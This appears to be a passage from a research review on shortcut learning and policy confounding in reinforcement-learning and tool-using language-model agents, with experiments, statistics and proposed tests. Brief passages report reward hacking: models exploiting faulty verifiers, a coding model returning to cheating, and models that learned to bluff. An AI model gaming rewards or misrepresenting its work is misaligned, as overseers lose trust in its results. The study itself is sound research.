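This is Suau's theorem. A common combination has a small advantage because the average it is compared with consists mostly of itself. A rare combination keeps nearly its full difference from the others. Suau calculated the values at cell 6 for policies that choose the better action with different probabilities:

| Probability of the better action | Visits to cell 6 with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
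| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 83.2% | +0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | +0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | +0.006 | −0.994 |

In every row, the raw value of moving right is 1 with the key and 0 without it. An agent trained on raw values therefore gets a full-strength update each time it opens the door and no update when it walks into the door without the key. The layout and starting point create part of this correlation. In the first row, an agent that moves at random already has the key on 83.2 per cent of its visits, and training raises that share.

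### Same average update, different batches

The choice of baseline affects training because each batch contains only a limited sample of actions, even though subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged.

Take an agent at cell 6 with the key that moves right 90 per cent of the time. Moving right has a value of 1 and moving left has a value of 0.95. In the notation of the earlier toy model, each move right changes the log-odds of moving right in proportion to 0.1 times its weight, and each move left in proportion to −0.9 times its weight. The average push per visit is the same either way:

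raw values: 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.0045

advantages: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.044 = 0.0045

With raw values, this small average is the difference between two large pushes that nearly cancel. In a batch with ten such visits, there is a 35 per cent chance that every move is to the right. The total push is then 1.0 with raw values and 0.006 with advantages. Other batches push the other way, but the large swings can make the agent almost certain to move right, and it then rarely samples the move that would correct this. Because visits with and without the key share a location, the extra push also makes the agent more likely to move right without the key.

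In Suau's experiments, agents trained with PPO on advantages did well in both the original and altered versions of all three environments, but agents trained on raw values did poorly in the altered versions. REINFORCE, Williams's simpler policy-gradient method, gave similar results. When Suau switched the key or the signal in the input, the agents trained on advantages changed their actions, while those trained on raw values largely ignored the switch except near the start of the T-Maze.

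Training on advantages may also have helped by keeping the agents' paths varied. In the T-Maze, agents trained on raw values settled on one path for each colour, whereas those trained on advantages kept using several equally short paths. With varied paths, an agent's location was a less reliable guide to the signal, so the agent had more reason to remember the signal. The experiments do not show how much of the benefit came from the varied paths and how much from the extra weight on rare events.

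Larger batches helped agents trained on raw values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze. A larger batch is more likely to include rare cases, but it can't include cases that the policy has stopped producing.

### Normalization undoes the protection

The agents in *Bad Habits* were also trained using PPO with advantages, but they failed. Suau suspected the cause was a step in most PPO implementations that normalizes the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In Key2Door, agents passed the test only when trained without this step. The earlier contrast between PPO and DQN was therefore partly due to an implementation choice, since on-policy training can avoid the habit in these mazes.

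Suau's explanation is that normalization removes the scaling in the theorem. Dividing all the advantages in a batch by a single number doesn't change the ratio between those of rare and common events, so the damage presumably occurs in batches without rare events. The advantages there are tiny, and normalization enlarges them to the usual size, so an agent with almost nothing left to learn keeps receiving large updates from its usual path.

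GRPO should offer only part of the protection. It compares responses only within a prompt, so it reduces the weight of common actions but does not increase the weight of rare prompts. It also normalizes rewards within each group. However, it learns nothing from groups in which every response gets the same reward, so an agent that always succeeds has less opportunity to forget. Nobody has tested the net effect of these differences.

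The theorem also assumes that training estimates Q from actual returns, while the baseline depends on what the agent represents. If a network learned Q from the same incomplete representation, the formula would not hold as stated.

### Skill first, shortcut second

In policy confounding, the agent's competence produces the correlation behind the shortcut, which is a different role from the one Yang and colleagues propose. The agent in the T-Maze has to find a reliable route before its location can stand in for the signal. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the source line marked every factual question from the first step, however well the agent searched.

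PPO's return in the altered mazes rose while the agent was still learning and fell after its policy had settled. The signal at first affected the agent's choice near the goal, then stopped affecting it. The stable, successful policy at the end of training therefore matters more than improvement itself. In the toy model of the source line, by contrast, the cue had almost no effect on an agent that had already learned when to search.

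Strictly, an agent needs only regular behaviour, not skill, to learn such a shortcut. The agent that never moves can ignore every variable despite having no skill. Reward training links skill to regularity because an agent tends to settle on whatever works. Skill without regularity should be harmless, and the agents that kept using several short paths through the T-Maze fit this prediction.

The habit explanation for the missing Python shortcut also depends on a correlation that the agent's own behaviour determines.

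### Evidence beyond small mazes

Suau and colleagues designed their mazes to expose policy confounding, and neither study shows how common it is in realistic tasks. It may also occur in drone racing. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports that policies trained with PPO on a single track in effect memorized one trajectory. Adding a gate along the path that a drone already flew made it crash. On a new track, another drone turned right at the start, as it had in training, and crashed. But a single track provides little variety however the agent behaves, so the agent's behaviour is not the only possible cause.

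No study appears to have tested policy confounding directly in a language-model agent. The closest is *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026), which examines whether agents that earn reward also learn the hidden state of their task. Each task is a small machine that changes state with every symbol. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It chooses some of the symbols, the rest are random, and it earns a reward if the machine finishes in an accepting state.

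Allchin first trained small recurrent networks on 153 such machines. For 106 of them, a linear probe could not adequately recover the state from the trained network, and the agent earned at least 85 per cent of the best achievable reward on only 2 of those. However, half of the symbols were random, which kept the agents' experience varied and would itself protect against policy confounding. Even so, on ten further machines the probe seemed to recover the state when Allchin tested it on the agent's own play, but not on random play.

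In a preliminary trial with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, Allchin found no case in which a model earned high reward without encoding the state. The models already encoded part of the state before training, and training did not erase it. This does not rule out policy confounding, because a model can encode information without using it. The T-Maze agents still had the signal in their input when it stopped affecting which goal they chose.

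Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that language-model agents trained on multi-turn tasks can drift into reasoning that varies from one attempt to the next but hardly depends on the problem. They attribute this to prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards. The reward then gives little direction, and the terms that keep the policy varied and close to its starting point dominate the update. This differs from policy confounding, in which the agent ignores information that it does not need on its usual path.

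Supervised training can also produce rigid routines. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Align While Search*, fine-tuned a language model on expert searches for household objects, then moved the objects. In 84.5 per cent of its searches, the agent visited the rooms in an order it had learned in training. That order came from the expert demonstrations, so the agent's own behaviour did not create the correlation.

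Reinforcement learning may even help when a model starts from such narrow data. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) took problems that models could solve and interrupted each model's reasoning with part of its reasoning about a different problem. On a shared set of mathematics problems, 15 models recovered 74.9 per cent of the time on average. Skill did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B, the best at ordinary mathematics, recovered 33.4 per cent of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4 per cent.

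Li and Goyal then took two small models that had learned from AM-Thinking-32B's correct solutions and trained them further with GRPO. The models' recovery rates improved by 15.3 to 28.9 per cent. Li and Goyal suggest that reinforcement learning exposed the models to failed attempts, which training on correct solutions had not. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) offers a similar explanation for why PPO generalized better than imitation in navigation tasks. This explanation fits the maze results, since an agent's own attempts are at first more varied than perfect demonstrations and become narrow only once the agent has settled on a strategy.

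## How to test for a shortcut and find its cause

A tool-using agent can follow a cue and still answer correctly, so comparing its accuracy with and without the cue can miss a shortcut or misjudge its size. The table shows this for the three search-like cues that Yang and colleagues put on factual questions. It gives each cue's effect on the trained agent when that cue appeared on grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K.

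| Cue | Change in search rate (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WEB_INDEX | +39.2 | −1.4 |
| REFERENCE | +20.1 | −2.8 |
| Answer tag | +9.5 | −11.8 |

The WEB_INDEX cue produced the most needless searches but hurt accuracy the least, so anyone checking only accuracy would have overlooked it and worried about the answer tag instead.

Accuracy can also fall when there is no shortcut. The WEB_INDEX line lowered the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 3.4 points, from 90.0 to 86.6 per cent, although the model searched on only 0.1 per cent of the problems with the line. It lowered the accuracy of the agent with the shortcut by only 1.4 points. Judged by accuracy alone, training seems to have made the model more robust to the line.

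### The paired test

In the paired test, researchers give the agent questions that do not need the tool, each with and without the cue, and record its tool calls and answers. They should also give the same pairs to the base model and to a model trained without the cue, as Yang and colleagues did, to tell how much of the effect comes from training with the cue.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses a similar baseline to study faulty verifiers. It trains a model in an environment without the fault, then trains another with the fault until its reward exceeds the first model's. The extra reward suggests that the second model may have found the loophole.

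Counting actions can still miss a small effect that measuring the probability of a call would reveal. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". They counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the suggested one. To avoid missing smaller effects, they also measured how much the cue raised the probability of the suggested answer.

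It also helps to test a similar string that never appeared in training, such as the same source line with a different number. If both lines raise the search rate equally, the agent has learned to respond to a kind of label rather than one exact string.

### How much error the test leaves

The Cell label is the one doubtful case among the swapped cues, and it illustrates how to estimate the error. The search rate on DeepMath was 5.3 per cent with the label and 1.8 per cent without it.

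Yang and colleagues do not state how many problems they tested. Assume it was 500, which fits their accuracy figures. (It does not fit all their search rates, since 5.3 per cent of 500 is 26.5 problems, so they may have calculated those differently.) If the two sets of responses are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.053 × 0.947/500 + 0.018 × 0.982/500) = 0.0117

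or about 1.2 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors on each side, which gives 1.2 to 5.8 points.

The responses are not independent, however, because both conditions use the same problems. Let b be the number of problems on which the agent searched only with the cue, c the number on which it searched only without it, and n the total. The standard error is then

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

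Yang and colleagues do not report b and c, but the two rates limit their possible values. The margin is 1.6 points on each side if the agent searched with the cue on every problem where it searched without the cue, and 2.3 points if it never searched both with and without the cue on the same problem. The interval excludes zero either way, so chance in the choice of problems probably doesn't explain the difference.

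That still does not show that training with the Cell label causes extra searches. The interval describes what would happen if this same agent attempted another 500 problems. A new training run would sample and reinforce different responses and produce a different agent, and a single run cannot show how much such agents vary.

Results from a single training run can be misleading. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used GRPO to train a model to decide when to speak in a group conversation, and measured how much its decisions depended on the content of its written reasoning. Three runs with the same reward gave effects of +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points. Each effect was statistically significant when tested on the run's individual decisions, but the sign differed between runs. If each run counts as one observation, the average is 2.9 points and the 95 per cent interval is −19.8 to +25.5.

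Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers comparing rewards should treat the training run as the unit of the experiment. The same applies to comparing cues. Suppose the true cue effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 500 problems, the total standard deviation for one run would be 3.2 points, and using 5,000 problems would reduce it only to 3.0. The margin of error would be about 8 points with three runs and about 3.4 with six. Three runs would be plenty to confirm an effect of 39.2 points, but six would only just distinguish an effect of 3.5 points from zero. The model trained without the cue also needs several runs, since its results vary in the same way.

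### Predictions that separate the causes

Once the paired test has established a shortcut, the next step is to find out why it formed. The proposed causes can all produce the same final cue effect, but when the effect grows and what removes it should depend on the cause.

| Main cause | When the cue effect should grow | What should prevent or weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence with the tool | Once the agent uses the tool reliably | Starting from an agent that uses the tool badly |
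| The reward gap | While calls pay and the agent is still undecided | Making the tool useless on the cue's own task |
| Habit | As calls become common on prompts with the cue | Keeping calls rare there, however skilful they are |
| The cue's meaning | Fastest for strings that suggest the tool | Using a meaningless string |
| How easily the model reads the cue | Fastest for conspicuous strings, whichever tool they mark | Making the cue harder to detect |
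| Uneven prompts | Whenever the cue predicts the task | Adding prompts that break the correlation |
| The agent's own regular behaviour | After the policy has settled | Keeping the agent's paths varied |

Several causes can operate at once, so an experiment should change one and hold the others as steady as possible.

**Whether the action helps.** The reward-gap explanation requires that searching help on the factual questions that carry the cue. Testing this requires comparing results with and without searching on the same questions. If the comparison is instead between questions where the agent searched and questions where it didn't, a useful search could look harmful, because the agent may search mostly on hard questions.

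*Search Wisely* (2025) tests each search step separately. It adds an instruction to answer that step from the agent's own knowledge, and counts the search as needless if the answer is equivalent. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) lets the agent search but replaces the result with the word "content". If accuracy does not fall, the agent was not benefiting from what the search returned. Asking the agent whether it needs a tool is less reliable, because in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) small changes in prompt format changed whether models said they needed one.

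The benefit has to be measured repeatedly because it can change a great deal during training. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same base model as in the experiment with cues. Before training, prompting it to use tools lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 90.2 to 64.6 per cent. On four sets of factual questions, its average score for overlap with the reference answers went from 12.2 to 11.2, so searching did not help there either. After GRPO, with tools available, its average on the factual questions was 46.8. A reward gap measured only in the base model would therefore be a poor guide to the gap that shaped the agent.

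Researchers can then check whether the cue effect varies with the benefit of calling the tool, which would support the reward-gap explanation, or with the success rate when using it, which would support the competence explanation.

Running the paired test on copies of the agent saved during training would show when the cue effect grows. If the effect appears while most searches still fail, the agent does not need to be competent with the tool for the effect to arise. If it grows mainly after the policy has settled, the agent's own regular behaviour is the more likely cause, as in the mazes.

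A fuller version of the swapped runs would add search-like, code-like and meaningless strings to both kinds of question, and use mathematics problems on which Python clearly helps. If the reward gap alone determines which strings become shortcuts, every string should work wherever using the tool raises the reward. If meaning determines it, a string should work only with the tool it suggests. If ease of reading determines it, the same strings should work best with both tools.

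To test whether uneven prompts cause the shortcut, researchers could vary the strength of the correlation by adding the cue to different numbers of mathematics problems. They could train on each mixture twice, once with no penalty for searching and once with a small penalty for searching on mathematics problems. If the reward gap matters, the added problems should weaken the cue's effect much more when searching on them lowers the reward. If only the proportions matter, the penalty should make little difference. Even with perfectly balanced prompts, a correlation that the agent creates through its own actions could remain.

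**Unusual situations.** To test for such a correlation, the experimenter has to put the agent somewhere it would not go by itself, as the patch of ice did in the maze. For a language-model agent, this could mean supplying the first few turns of a transcript. If the agent always searches before it calculates, the experimenter could give it a transcript in which the calculation came first. An agent that relies on its routine should then go wrong even without a cue in the prompt, while an agent with only a prompt shortcut should behave normally until the cue appears.

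### Finding the change inside the model

Researchers can also look for the parts of the network where training changed the response to a cue. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect of cues grew in 12 of 13 tests across five pairs of models. The exception was a test of a 70-billion-parameter pair, in which the final stage had changed the weights 1/45 as much as in the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family.

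They then swapped attention patterns between the earlier and later models in two of the smaller pairs. Attention patterns determine how much a model draws on each part of the text when it processes another part. Swapping them in six middle layers moved each model's response to suggested answers 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's.

Those figures overstate how precisely the cue's influence was located. In one of the two pairs, some randomly chosen sets of layers had as large an effect, because they included a later layer that also carried the cue's influence. Random sets without the relevant layers moved the response by less than 30 per cent.

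Swapping parts between saved copies of the search agent could show in the same way where the WEB_INDEX effect arises, but not why training produced it, because competence, reward gap and habit could all alter the same layers. A linear probe has a similar limit, since the models that had learned to bluff still encoded the distinction that their answers did not reflect.

### Changing the tool instead of the question

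A shortcut can also depend on the interface, meaning the names and formats of an agent's actions. An agent that has learned to write "click" in a shopping task may understand what clicking does, or it may just reproduce a word that worked in training. Either way, it gets the same score as long as the word stays the same.

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (February 2026), Gu, Li and colleagues introduced a test for this called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation). PIPE renames the actions but keeps the tasks, the effects of the actions and their written descriptions. One version uses synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and another uses meaningless symbols. The researchers applied PIPE to 16 environments.

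The agents in the study had learned by imitating a stronger model's demonstrations, so the results do not show what reinforcement learning does. On the shopping task WebShop, AgentLM-14B scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which did not have this training, rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols. However, the symbols themselves may have made the task harder, because GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with them.

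An agent can keep part of what it gained from training after the names are changed. Training on demonstrations raised Qwen3-8B's score on simulated science tasks by 26.1 points with the original names. The trained model still beat the untrained one by 11.8 points when synonyms replaced those names, and by 8.7 points when symbols did.

To check whether agents were still relying on the old names, Gu and colleagues counted calls to actions that no longer existed. In the three environments where the problem was worst, trained agents made such calls repeatedly, even after error messages, while untrained agents almost never did.

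They also built versions in which each action had both its old name and a synonym. They measured the agent's preference by a quantity called Interface Reliance:

IR = exp[(1/K) × Σ log((old + 1)/(new + 1))]

For each of K tasks, "old" and "new" are the numbers of calls made under the two names, averaged over two runs that listed the names in opposite orders. A value of 1 means no preference for either name. In a simulated household, the value was 9.91 for AgentLM-70B and 0.96 for GPT-3.5.

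The two tests can give different results. AgentLM-70B's score on WebShop fell from 50.2 to 2.3 when synonyms replaced the old names, and to 0 when symbols did. Yet its Interface Reliance there was 0.93, meaning it had no preference for the old names when both old and new were available. An experimenter who measured only this preference would have missed the problem.

PIPE also shows why a single measurement at the end of training may not be enough. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the demonstrations, its score on database tasks at first rose with the original names but fell with the new ones. The score with the new names later recovered, so stopping early because of the good original score would have left a more brittle agent.

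PIPE would complement the paired test of the search agent. The experimenter could rename the search action, explain the new name in the prompt and add the WEB_INDEX line to arithmetic problems. If the agent then used the new name more often, it would have linked the line to searching in general. If it kept writing the old name, it would have linked the line to that specific text.

### A clean result on a weak agent

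An agent can pass all these tests despite having learned a shortcut, because it is not yet competent enough to show it. For example, an agent that cannot write a valid Python call will have a cue effect of zero for Python, whatever association it has learned.

Gupta and colleagues counted a model as following a cue only if it gave the right answer without the cue and the suggested wrong answer with it. Four of the six base models hardly ever answered correctly in a chat format, so they could rarely meet that definition. When the researchers compared models in this format, the later training seemed to have increased cue-following in four of the six.

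Most of the bias that seemed newly learned was already present in the base models, which often followed cues in plain text, a format they could handle. The apparent increase in cue-following disappeared or reversed in three of those four models. Fine-tuning one base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, raised its cue-following in chat to the level of a fully fine-tuned model.

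The same could be true of part of the link between competence and shortcuts in tool use. To check, researchers should test weak agents in a format they can handle, measure the probability of starting a call as well as completed calls, and compare agents on questions that both can answer. This probably doesn't fully explain the missing Python shortcut, because the agents in that experiment did make some Python calls on factual questions. But the calls were rare enough that a weak association could have gone unnoticed.

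A clean result also applies only to the agent and training conditions tested. After a corrected reward had almost eliminated cheating in one coding model, Beigi and colleagues restored the faulty reward. Frequent cheating returned within 22 steps, whereas it had originally taken 164 to develop. A later, stronger agent needs its own test, although it won't necessarily cheat more, since stronger models cheated less in *SpecBench*.

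### The tool-necessity reward

Yang and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call, which almost eliminated the cue effects on mathematics. GPT-5 Nano judged whether each call was unnecessary based on the question, the tool's name and its input.

When the cue was present, agents trained with the penalty also scored 5.6 to 10.2 points higher in accuracy on GSM8K than agents trained without it. The reward clearly worked as a fix for needless searches on mathematics.

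It is much weaker evidence about what the agent learned. No training prompt combined the cue with mathematics, so the penalty never acted directly on the case the researchers later tested. The agent may have learned to decide from a question's content whether it needed to search, or the penalty may have made it search less on every question.

| Measurement | If the agent learned to judge the question | If the penalty suppressed searching generally | Reported? |
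| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches on mathematics | close to zero | close to zero | yes, close to zero |
| Searches on factual questions that need them | still common | much rarer | no |
| Accuracy on factual questions | about the same | lower | no |

The conclusion that this reward preserves task performance lacks its most important evidence without figures for the last two rows, because an agent that never searched again would also do well on arithmetic.

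### Could the penalty have stopped useful searches?

*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) gives a condition under which penalties cause tool use to collapse. If every tool call is penalized, and no tool raises the chance of a correct answer enough to offset the penalty, answering directly has the highest expected reward. GRPO then trains the agent to avoid all its tools.

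The experiment with cues penalised only rejected calls, by 0.5 each. If an answer takes m searches and the judge rejects each with probability q, the expected penalty is 0.5mq. Searching raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than that. In *Search-R1*, the model trained with search scored 15.9 points higher on Natural Questions than the one trained without it. If the benefit were the same here, a single search would stop being worthwhile once the judge rejected 32 per cent of searches. With two searches per question, the threshold would be 16 per cent. These are rough estimates, since the training and marking differed, but they show that a judge could discourage useful searches even if it rejected only a minority of searches.

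The judge's standard is whether a competent model could do without the tool. Such rejections are therefore plausible, because a competent model may know a fact that a 7-billion-parameter model does not. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) defines necessity separately for each model and finds that models make quite different errors on the same arithmetic tasks. Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call in 38.2 per cent of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B failed to make a necessary one in 30.1 per cent. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) labelled necessity by task alone, and found that suppressing a small model's calls significantly lowered its accuracy on the affected prompts.

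Other methods have also suppressed tool use in general. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, prompts that discouraged tool use reduced calls at every level of difficulty, including on hard tasks that needed them. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, one model trained without access to its tool later made fewer harmful calls, mainly because it called the tool less often rather than because it chose better when to call it.

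### Could the shortcut still be there?

Low search rates make it hard to tell whether the penalty removed the shortcut or only hid it. Before the penalty, the WEB_INDEX line multiplied the odds of a search on GSM8K by about 74. If the penalty had reduced the search rate to 0.001 per cent when the line was absent, the same multiplier would raise it to only about 0.07 per cent when the line was present. The paired test would show almost no difference, even though the line still multiplied the odds of a search by the same amount.

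One result counts against this. With the penalty, the agent from the WEB_INDEX run searched on 0.2 per cent of GSM8K problems both with and without the line. If the line still had its earlier effect, it should have raised that rate to about 13 per cent. This suggests the penalty did weaken the agent's response to the line on arithmetic, though 0.2 per cent probably represents only a few searches.

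The agent may also have learned only that mathematics never needs a search, and kept the shortcut for everything else. A test on mathematics cannot detect this, so the cue would have to appear on other questions that need no search, such as translations or facts the agent reliably knows.

### What selective tool use looks like

A repair has most clearly worked when the agent makes fewer unnecessary calls but still makes the necessary ones. *AdaVDR* (2026) measured this in an agent that answers questions about videos by searching for further evidence. When training took account of whether a call supplied something the model could not otherwise recover, the share of evidence-gathering steps that were necessary rose from 54.9 to 65.9 per cent on one test, and accuracy rose from 59 to 66 per cent.

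Chen and colleagues designed a penalty that depends on how well the model is already doing. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and made sure that at least two used no tools. If d is the share of wrong responses and a correct response makes k more calls than the most economical correct one, its reward is

d + (1 − d)e^(−k)

One extra call reduces the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.45 on an easy prompt with 14 correct responses, and from 1 to 0.92 on a hard prompt with two. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, however many calls it took, whereas under the fixed penalty of 0.5, a correct answer with two rejected calls earns nothing.

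Their 7-billion-parameter agent made 2.08 calls per factual question, compared with 2.87 under ordinary GRPO, and its average score rose from 46.8 to 51.6. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 60.2 to 63.5 per cent, but the number of calls hardly changed. The agent still made about one call per GSM8K problem, although the base model could solve 90.2 per cent of them without tools. An agent can therefore make far fewer calls on one task while still overusing tools on another.

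Other parts of the method contributed to these gains, but removing only the reward adjustment raised calls on one set of factual questions from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the score from 54.1 to 51.2. Chen and colleagues did not test spurious cues, so it is unknown whether this penalty would also remove a shortcut.

Yang and colleagues could run the missing test of the tool-necessity reward without further training if they kept their agents. They could give the agents unseen factual questions, with and without the cue, and sort the questions by whether the agent can answer them from memory. If the agent still searched when it could not answer from memory, and the cue no longer made it search when it could, the agent would have learned from the reward when to search.
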